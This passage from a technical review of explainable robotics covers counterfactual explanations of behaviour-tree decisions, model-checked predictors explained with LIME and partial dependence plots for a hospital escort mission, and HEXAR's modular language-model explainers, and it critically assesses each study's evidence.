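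A small tree for the medicine robot could look like this:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Condition: the corridor is clear
    - Action: drive on
  - Action: wait

If the corridor is clear, the robot drives on. If not, the condition fails, so the sequence fails too, and the fallback node runs its next option, which is to wait.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) demonstrates its method on a tree of this shape. It compares the method with an earlier one that answers "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node above the current one. For the waiting robot, the answer would be the fallback node, which a nurse would not understand.

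Their own software turns the tree into a causal model. Its variables describe whether each node ran, what it returned, which action it chose and the state of the world at the time. The software derives from the tree how the nodes affect one another, but developers have to supply the rest, such as which facts each node reads or changes and how those facts depend on each other.

To explain an event, the software changes one possible cause at a time, recalculates the effects and checks whether the alternative in the question occurs. Here is the search for the question "Why did the corridor check fail instead of succeeding?"

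| Change made in the model | What the corridor check returns | Is it a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback node does not run | Nothing valid, because the check never runs | No |
| The sequence node does not run | Nothing valid, because the check never runs | No |
| The check does not run | Nothing valid | No |
| The corridor is clear | Success | Yes |

The check therefore failed because the corridor was not clear, and would have succeeded if it had been. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't drive on, the search finds two reasons: the check failed, and the corridor was not clear. If no single change produces the alternative, the software tries combinations of two or more changes, up to a set limit.

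The method is temporal because an action can change a fact that a later node reads. The model keeps separate copies of the fact from before and after the change, and the robot's log makes it possible to answer follow-up questions about earlier ticks. For example, if the robot itself had left a trolley in the corridor, the answer to a second "why" could be that action.

Love and colleagues tested whether the search could find a cause they already knew. They changed one fact at the start of a simulated run, looked for the first difference in behaviour and asked the software to explain it. In 1,800 comparisons with small random trees, the change affected behaviour 687 times, and the software included the changed fact among its reasons every time. The slowest explanation took 0.37 seconds.

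They then simulated a robot that runs a memory exercise in which a person has to repeat a sequence of items. The robot's tree has 33 nodes and depends on 26 facts about the task and the person. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 runs, and the search again found the changed fact every time, in about half a second on average.

The software got a perfect score partly because the developers gave it a causal model that matched the simulation. Nobody has such a model of a hospital, and Love and colleagues show that the software can't give explanations that depend on a link missing from its model. A run also counted as a success if the right fact appeared anywhere in the list of explanations. In the memory exercise the list contained 9.7 explanations on average and as many as 37, which is far too many for a nurse. The method also assumes that each node always gives the same result for the same input.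 This is often false on a robot with noisy sensors, and Love and colleagues consider the assumption probably the method's biggest limitation.

Two language models, Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, received the same information. Depending on the model and prompt, the changed fact appeared in only 6% to 53% of their answers, which took 2 to 24 seconds on average. The comparison somewhat favours the search, since one prompt asked for a single reason while the search could return dozens. Both language models are also small and old by now. But they sometimes cited facts that did not exist in the task, which a search through the task model can't do. It makes sense to let the search find the causes and to use a language model only for the wording, if at all.

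### Comparing whole plans

A robot may make a choice because of a step much later in its plan, so a single belief or failed check can't always explain it. Suppose the nurse asks why the robot took the main lift instead of the service lift. The software can require the planner to use the service lift, have it find the best plan that does so, and compare that plan with the original. The comparison might show that the medicine would have reached the ward at 10:07, seven minutes late.

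*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts explanation methods by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causation, whose three rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about the service lift belong on the top rung, imagining, because the robot has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. The paper puts Stange and colleagues' robot on the middle rung, doing, because it explains what it is doing from its present needs and situation.

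*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes an agent that compares courses of action under a set of rules. In its shopping example, a user can ask, "Why didn't you buy everything?" The agent first checks that the question's premise is true and that a different outcome was possible. If so, it compares what it did with an alternative that would have produced the other outcome. The user can then ask how the agent would have achieved that outcome and which rules it would have broken.

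The software assumes that the agent always acts optimally, so the agent never considers that the alternative might have been better. Planners on real robots often settle for a plan that is good enough, so a comparison could well find a better one, which the explainer should then report. Even when the original plan is better, the comparison may only justify the robot's choice, because it explains the choice only if the planner actually compared the two plans at the time.

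### When the belief is wrong

With a complete log and an accurate model of the decision-maker, these methods can be used to identify the exact belief that triggered a plan or the condition that blocked it. They reveal much less about where the belief came from. If the perception software misidentifies a coat stand as a patient, the medicine robot will report that it stopped because a patient was approaching. This explanation is faithful, since the belief did cause the stop, but the belief was false. "I stopped because I believed a patient was approaching" would be more accurate, and it might prompt the nurse to check.

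She could then ask why the robot believed it. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) describes a robot that accepts questions such as "Why did you believe the white block was on the green can?" It constructs a proof tree, which sets out the statements that an answer rests on. This works well for a belief that the robot has inferred from other beliefs. But every proof relies on some statements that it doesn't prove, and one of the published trees ends in the statement that the white block was on the green can at step 0. If the vision software had got that wrong, the explanation would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

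Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching the camera image, which would let a person see the coat stand but not why the software mistook it for a patient. If a learned detector produced the belief, there may be no rule or condition to look up.

Marfil and colleagues treat such perceptual errors as a separate problem. The robot, or an engineer, recreates the situation in a simulator and repeats the perception until the cause becomes clear. With the coat stand, that could mean changing the lighting or viewing angle until the robot no longer mistakes it for a patient. This method works only if somebody can reconstruct what the sensors picked up at the time, and the robot may already have overwritten the images.

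## Explaining why a human-robot mission succeeds or fails

A mission can fail even when the robot had a good reason for every decision. Suppose a robot escorts an elderly patient to an examination. It waits when she falls behind and lets her rest when she is tired, but they arrive after the deadline. The log can be used to explain each wait, but they were late because of the combination of her walking speed, her fatigue and the deadline.

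In *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, Bersani and colleagues deal with questions about such joint outcomes. Their example takes place in a hospital ward with a waiting room, a storage room and an analysis room, where the doctor examines patients. The robot has four services to perform, in this order:

1. Escort a patient from the entrance to the waiting room.
2. Follow the doctor to the storage room to fetch equipment.
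3. Carry the equipment to the analysis room, again following the doctor.
4. Escort the patient from the waiting room to the analysis room.

The doctor wants to know what is tiring the patient, and the system administrator wants to know which controller settings make the mission more likely to finish on time.

### Six levels of explainability

Bersani and colleagues grade systems by the kind of explanation they can give. X is again the thing to explain, and the context is the set of factors that may affect X.

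| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explainability | Ignores anything that needs explaining |
| 2 | Recognition of the need | Registers that a group needs X explained, and collects data about the context |
| 3 | Local | Explains how the factors influence X in one specific context |
| 4 | Global | Explains how changes in the factors influence X on average |
| 5 | Collective local | Does the same as level 3 with several cooperating agents, each of which has data on only part of the context |
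| 6 | Collective global | Does the same as level 4 with several such agents |

The doctor's question about one patient belongs to level 5, and the administrator's question about settings in general belongs to level 6. Answering either requires data from several agents. In an example from the paper, a fast doctor and a fast robot together strongly affect the patient's fatigue, but only if the patient is unsteady. An explainer with data on the robot alone would miss this.

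The levels describe scope, not quality, so a higher level is not necessarily better. A doctor with one tired patient needs a level 5 explanation more than a level 6 one, and a system can reach level 6 with explanations that are false. "Collective" also somewhat overstates what Bersani and colleagues built, because the agents contribute measurements but a single explainer works out each explanation.

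### From a mission description to a model

Most of the work happens before the mission. An engineer describes the mission in a small, purpose-built language. In the published excerpt, the patient is young, sick and inattentive and walks at 40 cm/s, while the doctor is elderly, healthy and focused and walks at 100 cm/s. Four more lines list the services. Software then translates the description into a network of stochastic hybrid automata.

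An automaton consists of states and rules for moving between them. In a hybrid automaton, quantities such as battery charge also change continuously within a state, according to differential equations. In a stochastic one, some of the moves and rates are random. The five automata in the hospital network represent the patient, the doctor, the robot, its battery and its controller.

*Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) describes the patient's automaton in more detail. It presents EASE (exploration, analysis and explanation), an earlier version of the method, and uses the same mission. The patient is either standing or walking, and fatigue rises during walking and falls during standing. Each time the patient starts or stops walking, the software draws a new rate of change from a distribution that depends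 on the patient's age and health. When the controller suggests walking, a "focused" patient complies with probability 0.99 and a "nominal" one with probability 0.95. Patients can also start walking without being told.

### Statistical model checking

Ordinary model checking explores every possible behaviour of a model, which is impractical for a model with this many possibilities. Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and counts how often a property holds. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, had already used it for missions involving people, with a tool called Uppaal. In slightly simplified notation, the property for the hospital mission is

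*ψ* = ◇≤*τ* (*s*₁ ∧ *s*₂ ∧ *s*₃ ∧ *s*₄)

where *s*ᵢ becomes true once service *i* has succeeded. The diamond means "eventually", so the formula requires all four services to succeed within the time limit *τ*. If 90 of 100 simulated missions satisfy it, the estimated probability of success is 0.9. Uppaal also calculates a confidence interval, which was 0.1 wide in the EASE experiments. For the doctor's question, it estimates the highest fatigue that the patient can be expected to reach within the time limit.

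Each estimate applies to one setting, meaning one value for every factor. The mission has 17 factors:

- attention, health, age group and walking speed, for both the patient and the doctor
- the doctor's starting position, as two coordinates
- the robot's speed and battery charge
- four controller settings, which are the minimum and maximum distance between robot and person and the minimum and maximum fatigue
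- the time limit

Most of these can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many settings. Bersani and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, with every value in a range equally likely, and ran the model checker on each.

### Training a predictor

The model checker is too slow to use while a patient is walking down the corridor. In the EASE experiments, it took 436 seconds per setting on average. A machine-learning model trained to estimate the model checker's result from the factor values took 72 microseconds, about six million times faster.

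The predictor returns a number between 0 and 1 for fatigue, but it learns mission success from yes-or-no labels. A setting is labelled a success if its estimated probability of success exceeds a threshold that the user chooses. A predicted success of 0.3 therefore means that the predictor gives a 30% chance that the setting belongs to the "success" class, not that the mission has a 30% chance of finishing on time.

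Bersani and colleagues compared five types of predictor on training sets of 100 to 800 settings. Accuracy levelled off at about 600 settings. Model checking that many took around 6.5 days, while training and testing each predictor took less than three seconds. They report about 10 minutes per model-checking run in the text, but their table gives 563,768 seconds for 600 settings, or nearly 16 minutes each.

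A hospital that changed the mission would have to repeat the model checking, but the time this takes seems to depend heavily on the set-up. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) used the same hospital mission on another machine, with narrower ranges for the factors, and the model checker took about 16 seconds per setting on average.

The best predictor of fatigue was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Its median mean squared error was 0.01, or a typical error of about ten percentage points. The best predictor of success was a gradient boosting machine, which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. Its median AUC was 0.96. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful setting above a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

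In the EASE experiments, the predictor correctly identified 294 of 307 failures and 182 of 194 successes on new settings. The paper reports both error rates as below 3% because it divides the errors by the total number of predictions. However, the predictor wrongly predicted success for 13 of the 307 settings that fail, or about 4%. All these figures measure agreement with the model checker, so they don't show how well either the predictor or the model checker matches a real ward.

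### From sensors to an explainer

Once the mission starts, sensors publish their readings on a topic for each agent. For each agent, a program called a local monitor cleans and combines the readings, then passes the results on to a topic for each explanation requirement, such as "patient fatigue, for the doctor". An explainer subscribes to that topic and keeps the latest value of every factor it needs. When the doctor asks a question, the explainer runs the predictor on those values and applies an explanation method to the prediction. The software stores the messages by event sourcing, so it can reconstruct an explanation from earlier in the mission.

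This makes adding a stakeholder fairly quick. If a nurse also wants to know about fatigue, engineers can train another predictor on the existing results in seconds. But a question about a new outcome, such as how long the patient waits alone, would need new model-checking runs.

Some of the factors are hard to obtain, though. A robot can measure how fast a patient walks, but no ordinary sensor shows whether the patient is "inattentive". A person would have to enter that by hand, or another program would have to guess it. If the value is wrong, the doctor gets an explanation based on a false description of the patient.

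Bersani and colleagues leave the controller settings out of both the explanation and the inputs to the doctor's predictor. Leaving them out of the inputs is a mistake. If the administrator lowers the fatigue level at which the controller tells the patient to stop walking, the doctor's forecast stays the same. It would be better to give the predictor every factor and leave the controller settings out of the display.

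### LIME and the doctor's question

A random forest contains too many trees for a person to follow. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple approximation of the predictor that only has to be accurate near the current setting. It is "model-agnostic" in that it works with any predictor, since it needs only the inputs and outputs.

LIME first generates many variations of the current setting, for instance with a slower patient or a doctor who starts elsewhere. It runs the predictor on each variation and gives more weight to those closest to the current setting. Then it fits a simple model to the results:

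*ĝ* = arg min over *g* ∈ *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the predictor, *x* is the current setting and *G* is the set of simple models *g* that LIME can choose from. The function *π*ₓ measures how close each variation is to *x*. *L* is the error in *g*'s reproduction of the predictor's results, with more weight on variations close to *x*. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, which favors models with few factors. The chosen model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation. In the doctor's case, a positive weight means that a factor raises the predicted fatigue.

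In the published example, the patient's predicted fatigue is 79%. The factor with the largest weight, +0.31, is that the patient is elderly. A robot speed above 82.3 cm/s has a weight of −0.29, so it lowers the prediction. The plot also lists the patient's walking speed, the doctor's walking speed and the doctor's starting position. The doctor can't change the patient's age but can change the last two factors, and new values for them lower the prediction to 43%.

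The text gives the doctor's walking speed as 65.9 to 82.4 cm/s, but the plot shows that range for the patient and 64.8 to 82.2 cm/s for the doctor. Presumably the doctor's speed changed, because it has dropped out of the top five factors in the second plot, while the patient's appears unchanged. The error doesn't affect the result, but it shows how easily a reader can confuse the labels "p_speed" and "d_speed", and a doctor who did so would try to slow down the wrong person.

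The drop of 36 percentage points is well above the predictor's typical error. But both percentages come from the random forest, and the paper does not compare either with a model-checking result for the same setting.

It is also unclear why the doctor's starting position would affect the patient's fatigue. A LIME weight shows how much a factor matters to the prediction, but not why. A doctor who takes longer to fetch the equipment may give the patient more time to rest in the waiting room. Or the time limit may pass before the patient's second walk, leaving the patient well rested because the mission failed. The doctor's explainer can't distinguish these cases because it predicts only fatigue, so a doctor would also need to see the mission's predicted success.

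A weighted sum also can't show that the doctor's speed and the robot's speed matter only for an unsteady patient, which is the example that Bersani and colleagues use to motivate level 5. It adds up the effects of the two speeds and the patient's health separately. To find out that the speeds matter only for an unsteady patient, the doctor would have to request and compare explanations for a steady patient and an unsteady one.

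The EASE study includes a better test, because Bersani and colleagues checked the change suggested by LIME's explanation. They started with a healthy elderly patient and a robot moving at 40 cm/s, for which the predicted success was 0.028. LIME gave its largest weight, 0.35, to the robot's low speed. When they raised the speed to 85 cm/s, the prediction rose to 0.969. Model checking gave a probability of success between 0 and 0.1 at the lower speed and between 0.87 and 0.97 at the higher one, so the suggested change did work in the model in this one case.

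### Partial dependence plots and the administrator's question

The administrator has to choose settings for many future missions, so an explanation of one mission is not much help. A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction changes, on average, as one or two factors change. To calculate a point on the plot, the software fixes the chosen factor at some value, say a robot speed of 60 cm/s. It combines this value with the other factors from each sampled setting, runs the predictor on every combination and averages the results. Then it repeats the procedure for the next speed. The formula is

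*h*(*a*) = E[ *f*(*a*, *B*) ] = ∫ *f*(*a*, *b*) d*P*(*b*) ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*a*, *b*ᵢ)

where *a* is the value of the chosen factor, *B* stands for all the other factors with distribution *P*, and *b*ᵢ contains their values in the *i*th of *n* sampled settings.

The EASE study calculated these averages for the patient's attention and health together:

| Patient's attention | Healthy | Sick | Unsteady |
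|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Nominal | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Inattentive | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A plot of health alone gives healthy patients a predicted success of about 0.5, which is the average of the table values 0.75, 0.75 and 0.01. This average hides that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the patient pays attention. A plot of health and attention together shows this, but only if somebody thinks to make it.

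The result for inattentive patients also partly reflects the modellers' own assumption, because they chose how often each type of patient follows the robot's suggestions.

For the administrator, Bersani and colleagues plotted the two distance settings together and the two fatigue settings together. The controller tells the patient to stop walking at the maximum fatigue level and lets the patient walk on below the minimum. The paper recommends a maximum of 80% and a minimum between 25% and 35%.

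These settings have a small effect, with predicted success varying only between about 0.26 and 0.33 across the whole fatigue plot. The predictor separates successes from failures well (AUC 0.96), so most of the difference must come from other factors. The patient's attention and health had far larger effects in the EASE study. An administrator who looked at the slope of the surface without reading the axis could easily expect too much from the recommended settings.

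The recommendation is also questionable because Bersani and colleagues sampled maximum fatigue only from 50% to 80%. The recommended value is at the edge of that range, so the plot can't show whether a higher value would be better still. A higher maximum would give the administrator a few points of predicted success, but it also lets patients become more tired before the robot allows them to rest, and the doctor was using the same system to reduce their fatigue. The paper doesn't discuss this conflict. The group's later *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming* (2026) addresses it with software that looks for changes that balance the agents' performance against people's comfort.

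### Explaining a prediction instead of a decision

LIME and the partial dependence plot describe a predictor that learned from simulations of a model of the ward. They do not explain the robot's own decisions, so a nurse cannot use them to find out why the robot has stopped in the corridor. With a BDI agent, the explainer looks up the belief and the plan that led to an action.

What the doctor sees on the screen depends on four approximations: the automata approximate the ward, the simulations estimate what the automata do, the predictor approximates the simulation results, and LIME approximates the predictor. Bersani and colleagues carefully measured the predictor's error against the simulation results. For the automata, they cite an earlier paper that compares the model with a real deployment. They based the fatigue values on experiments with people, including a study of leg muscles during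 treadmill walking, but a sick person walking through a hospital may tire differently.

The distinction matters most when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the predictor predicts that the mission will succeed, but the patient arrives late. If the doctor asks for an explanation, LIME lists the reasons for the prediction. The list may be faithful to the predictor, but it doesn't explain why the patient was late. To find that out, somebody would have to check the robot's log.

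### When the factors are causes

Bersani and colleagues explicitly modelled success as a function of the factors, and they write that this lets the administrator interpret the plots causally. A better justification is that age and speed are independent in the settings they sampled. In real hospital records, elderly patients would tend to walk more slowly, so it would be hard to tell whether age or speed had made them tired. In the sampled settings, if slow patients do worse on average, their speed must be the cause, much as in a randomised trial. This reasoning is sound as long as the claim is about the model and the predictor reproduces the model accurately.

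The explanation doesn't hold for the ward if the model is wrong about how people behave. The mission description gives each person a walking speed that doesn't depend on the robot's. If real patients hurry to keep up with a fast robot, raising its speed will tire them more than the model predicts. This could reverse the result in the doctor's plot, where a high robot speed reduces fatigue.

The reasoning also fails if an important factor is missing. The EASE paper notes that the number of people in the ward and the level of bustle vary a lot during the day, but neither is among its factors. If a crowd delays the robot every noon, LIME can only divide the prediction among the factors it has, such as the battery or the patient's age, and the doctor might then change something that had nothing to do with the delay.

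Even with a good model, the averages depend on the mix of patients. Uniform sampling makes a third of the patients inattentive and a third unsteady. In a ward where nearly everybody is unsteady, the average effect of a controller setting could be quite different. An administrator could correct for this by recalculating the plots with the ward's own mix, which takes very little time because the predictor is fast.

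### Later checks and the missing doctors

The group's later work shows that a predictor can do well on random settings and still mislead someone looking for an improvement. Benecchi and colleagues used software to search for changes that would raise the probability of success above 0.9, and 50 of 100 attempts failed. In *Proactive self-adaptation*, the predictor guided changes to 1,000 mission settings, and the model checker confirmed an improvement in 75% of them.

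The search is part of the problem because it picks settings for which the predictor gives a high value, including settings where that value is too high by mistake. A doctor who adjusts the factors by hand until the forecast looks good does the same thing. The EASE paper sensibly recommends confirming any suggested change with the model checker. This is feasible when people are planning a mission, but the check takes several minutes, which is too long when the patient is already walking.

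Both studies test the predictor against other models. Benecchi and colleagues state that they do not address differences between their reference model and the real system.

The group also hasn't published evidence that doctors or administrators can use the explanations. In the 2023 architecture paper, Bersani and colleagues judged for themselves whether the plots would be understandable, and they listed a study with real stakeholders as future work. The project page for *Human-Machine Interaction, Intersymbolic AI and Explainability* at KASTEL, a research institute in Karlsruhe, lists five papers from 2023 to 2026, and none of their titles mentions such a study.

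*Participatory design for explainable robots* (Gebelli, Ros and Garrell Zulueta, 2024) reports the first steps of a design process carried out with people in a geriatric unit. In this process, designers first find out what would make an application usable, then design the interface with users, and only then decide what the robot should do. The study did not test explanations of mission outcomes. Working in this order would probably have caught an unclear label in the doctor's plot early. The label reads "2345.99 < d_pos_x <= 3133.32", which means that the doctor starts between about 23 and 31 metres along the ward's horizontal axis.

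## Answering questions about a robot made of many modules

Looking up a plan in a BDI agent or searching a behaviour tree explains one part of a robot, but users usually ask about the whole robot. Suppose a user asks a home robot to fetch coffee from the kitchen, and the coffee never arrives. When she asks why, the explanation might involve the task planner, which may have left out a step, or the navigation software, which may have detected a blocked doorway. The robot may also have asked somebody for help and got no reply. The user can't direct her question to the right module because she doesn't know what modules the robot has.

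An engineer can give one language model the records from every module and have it work out the answer. Alternatively, the engineer can write a separate explainer for each module and add a selector that decides which one should answer.

### One language model for everything

Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, used a single language model. Their software searches the robot's logs for entries related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, is a common way of giving a language model facts it did not learn in training. They tried it on a navigation test from the European Robotics League, a social robotics competition, and technical users judged the explanations in a questionnaire.

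The approach is attractive because nobody has to write an explainer for each module, so in principle it suits any robot that runs ROS. But *HEXAR* points out that it has so far been validated only for navigation. The users' ratings also don't show whether the explanations were true.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a system that gives explanations without waiting for a question. A four-legged robot guides a person to a destination while a language model regularly receives a batch of perception data and the next few waypoints on the planned route. The time between explanations is the number of camera frames in a batch divided by the frame rate, so 30 frames at 10 per second would give one explanation every three seconds. The waypoints give the model the robot's actual planned route but not the planner's reasons for it, so the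 model still has to infer, for example, that the robot is turning left because of a chair.

*RACCOON* (Bustamante Gomez, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shorten the language model's prompt on EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm. Several of EDAN's modules can describe their current state in text, and the software puts only the relevant descriptions in the prompt. An earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules* (Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues), explains how the selection works. The team collected 322 example questions and labelled most of them with the module that could answer them. The software converts each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together, and trains a classifier on the vectors. For a new question, it takes the classifier's choice and adds the labels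 of the two most similar examples. In a test on the example questions, this selection included the right label 93.5% of the time.

The RACCOON paper illustrates the benefit with a microwave that EDAN's object locator has missed. A vision model given the camera image may answer that it can locate the microwave, because the microwave is in the picture. RACCOON answers that the robot can't locate one, which is more useful to someone who wonders why the robot won't open the microwave.

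On 63 questions about two scenes, 92.1% of RACCOON's answers agreed with the robot's internal knowledge, compared with 31.7% for a vision model that had only the image. The comparison favors RACCOON because the vision model had no access to the knowledge its answers had to match. The researchers call the results preliminary because one of them did all the marking.

A second, more informative experiment gave the language model the descriptions from every module. Answers took 9.35 seconds on average instead of 3.99. The share of truthful answers also fell, though that comparison used only 12 questions. The result surprised Bustamante and colleagues because the model is generally good at finding a fact in a long text. They suspect that their prompt or their compressed version of the model was partly responsible.

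### Five explainers and a selector

*HEXAR* goes further and gives each module an explainer that uses a method suited to it. The robot emits a sequence of events, *V*. An explainer *e* is a pair ⟨*f*ₑ, *V*ₑ⟩, where *V*ₑ is the part of *V* that it receives, and *f*ₑ is a function that produces the text of the explanation:

*x*ₑ = *f*ₑ(*q*, *C*)

Here *q* is the user's question and *C* is the context, which contains the task and when it ran, the sequence of skills, whether each one succeeded, and whether the plan was valid. The selector computes *C*, chooses one or more explainers, and merges their texts if it chose more than one. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a similar design by Houzé and colleagues, in which a central component called Spotlight connects several local explainers.

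The researchers built HEXAR for TIAGo, a wheeled robot, which they set up to do household tasks. It has five explainers:

| Module | How the explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the user's instruction, the plan, any errors in it and the status of each skill |
| Navigation | A language model reads the filtered navigation logs, with examples of what can go wrong |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success, and a language model words it |
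| Speech | A fixed sentence covers one failure, which is running out of time during a long utterance |
| Pizza recommendation | LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most to the recommendation |

The selector first checks the latest plan. If the plan is invalid or a skill has failed, it chooses the explainer for the affected module, regardless of the question. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question. This version always chooses exactly one explainer, so it never has to merge explanations.

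Checking for failures first makes sense because a question like "What happened?" contains no details for a language model to use. But the module that reports a failure may not have caused it. If the robot can't reach a person because it has lost track of its position, the help skill fails, but the cause is in navigation. One explainer can call another to deal with this, but the researchers say such dependencies were fairly limited in their version.

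### The charging robot

In one test situation, the robot is plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. The user asks for coffee and the planner produces a valid plan, but the navigation skill fails. The selector finds the failure and calls the navigation explainer. The answer is "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation."

For comparison, the researchers also ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the results. The merged answer gave the right reason, but it also wrongly faulted the plan, saying that the robot had tried to go to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen. The planner's explainer is a language model used to explain what went wrong, so it presumably found a fault in the only material it had. A user who heard the merged answer might unplug the robot and then waste time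 rewording her request.

### Results of the HEXAR test

The researchers prepared 20 situations. Four concerned planning, six navigation, eight asking for help, one speech and one pizza. They caused many of the problems themselves, for example by placing obstacles in the robot's way or inserting a faulty plan, so they knew the true causes. TIAGo went through each situation in a studio apartment with three versions of the instruction, which gave 60 recorded runs. The researchers asked three questions about each run, ranging from "What happened?" to questions about a specific problem, which produced 180 explanations for each method.

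One comparison method was the merged version. The other was a single language model that read the same logs and parameter values as HEXAR.

| Method | Gives the true cause | Includes something false | Accurate | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

An explanation counts as accurate if it gives the true cause and includes nothing false. The two comparison methods are about equally accurate, but the merged version usually finds the cause and then adds something untrue, while the single model more often misses the cause.

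The single model was competitive on navigation, planning, speech and pizza. It fell behind mainly on asking for help, a complex skill in which the robot has to detect a person, approach them, ask and wait for confirmation. Eight of the 20 situations involved this skill, so the gap might be much smaller for a robot that rarely asks for help.

HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. The explanations were 93% accurate, which means about a dozen were wrong. Nearly all these errors occurred after a correct selection, so better explainers would improve the results more than a better selector would.

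The one wrong selection came in a run where the planner had left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book. The robot carried out every step in its plan, so no skill failed. For the question "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the selector's language model chose navigation, probably because the question mentions going somewhere. The navigation explainer returned only a message that there wasn't enough information. The error was fairly harmless because this refusal didn't mislead anybody.

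Three co-authors marked the explanations, but the procedure limited the risk of bias. They worked independently, on a randomised table that concealed the method, and disagreed on only about 1% of the marks. They could also check each explanation against the true cause, which left less room for opinion than rating how helpful an explanation is.

A more serious problem is that the explainers covered failures the researchers had foreseen. The speech explainer can explain one failure, which is also the only speech situation in the test. The navigation explainer's prompt contained a long list of possible problems. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the explainers would handle a failure nobody expected. The 180 explanations also come from only 20 situations, and nine explanations of the same charging robot are not independent tests, so the paper's very low p-values probably overstate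 how certain the result is. The researchers caution that they tested one use case and one implementation.

The paper also almost certainly mislabels standard deviations as variances. It reports a variance of 0.45 for the single model's 73%, but the variance of a score that can only be 0 or 1 is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean, and this can't exceed 0.25. For 73%, the variance is about 0.20 and the standard deviation about 0.44, close to the printed value. The means are unaffected. If the runtime figures are mislabeled too, HEXAR's standard deviation was 1.66 seconds, nearly as large as its mean, presumably because a fixed sentence is available at once while a language model takes several seconds.

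Every language model in the test was Phi-4, which can run on a gaming graphics card. That makes it a reasonable choice for a home robot, since the logs can stay in the house. Much stronger models are now available and may well handle long logs better. The advantage in accuracy could then shrink, though reading the whole log will still take longer than reading one module's records.

### Joining the explainers together

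*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) proposed an architecture like HEXAR's and listed the problems of making it work. Each module has its own explainer and its own black-box recorder, because a planner and an image classifier need to record different things. The user sees a single interface that hides these separate parts.

In Winikoff's opening scenario, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform any other manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second reason. After more questions, the investigator learns that the image-processing module failed to classify the pedestrian as human because of the packages the person was carrying.

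To support follow-up questions, the interface has to let people question each part of an answer separately. Each part also needs a reference to the module it depends on, so the interface can send the next question to that module. HEXAR's test used only single questions, so it doesn't show whether a user could trace "I couldn't reach anybody" to the navigation fault that caused it.

Sending a question to the right explainer is itself difficult. Winikoff suggests that the interface could send every question to all explainers, and those that can't help could reply "don't ask me". This fails if an explainer answers a question it should decline, as the planner's explainer did in the merged version of HEXAR when asked about the charging robot. Another option is to tag each action with the module that chose it, but a decision may pass through several modules. In the car example, the sensing module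 detects an obstacle but can't brake because of the car behind, so it calls the rules module. The rules module rules out changing lanes and calls the planner, which selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. A tag that names only the planner would omit the roles of the sensing and rules modules.

Tags also don't help with "Why didn't you do Y?", since nobody can tag an action that never happened. In HEXAR's mistake over the living room, for example, the selector would have needed to know which module could have chosen the trip before it could find the right explainer.

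Either the black boxes must record the alternatives, or the explainer must be able to run its module again and explore them. Luckcuck and colleagues propose the second option, a dry run, for their inspection rover. An explainer could likewise run a pedestrian detector on several variants of an image to find out what affects its output. Rerunning modules also reduces the data to store, but the explainer is then no longer cleanly separate from the system it explains. HEXAR is designed as an add-on that leaves the robot's software unchanged, so it depends largely on what the modules already report.

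Winikoff also suggests using separate hardware or encryption to protect the black boxes from tampering, but an explainer can still draw the wrong conclusion from unaltered records.

### Fluent and false

Language models make this problem worse because they write equally well whether or not their input includes the cause. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), for example, describes a robot that uses a language model to explain how it avoids obstacles. The model's prompt contains a caption of the camera image and a summary of a heatmap, but nothing about the route. It asks for one sentence that ends with a "random suitable rerouting phrase" of the model's choice. The robot could therefore say that it sees a chair and is going round to the left while the planner takes it to the right.

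One remedy is to take the facts from another source and use the language model only for the wording. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) takes them from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate. This keeps the facts logically consistent, but the explanation can still name the wrong cause. For example, the robot could consistently give an obstacle as the cause when the real cause is a fault in its map.

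A direct test is to change the alleged cause, keep everything else the same and run the robot again. The merged answer about the charging robot makes two claims, and each can be tested:

1. Unplug the robot, keep the original plan and ask for the coffee again. If the robot now fetches it, the charger was a cause and the plan was fine.
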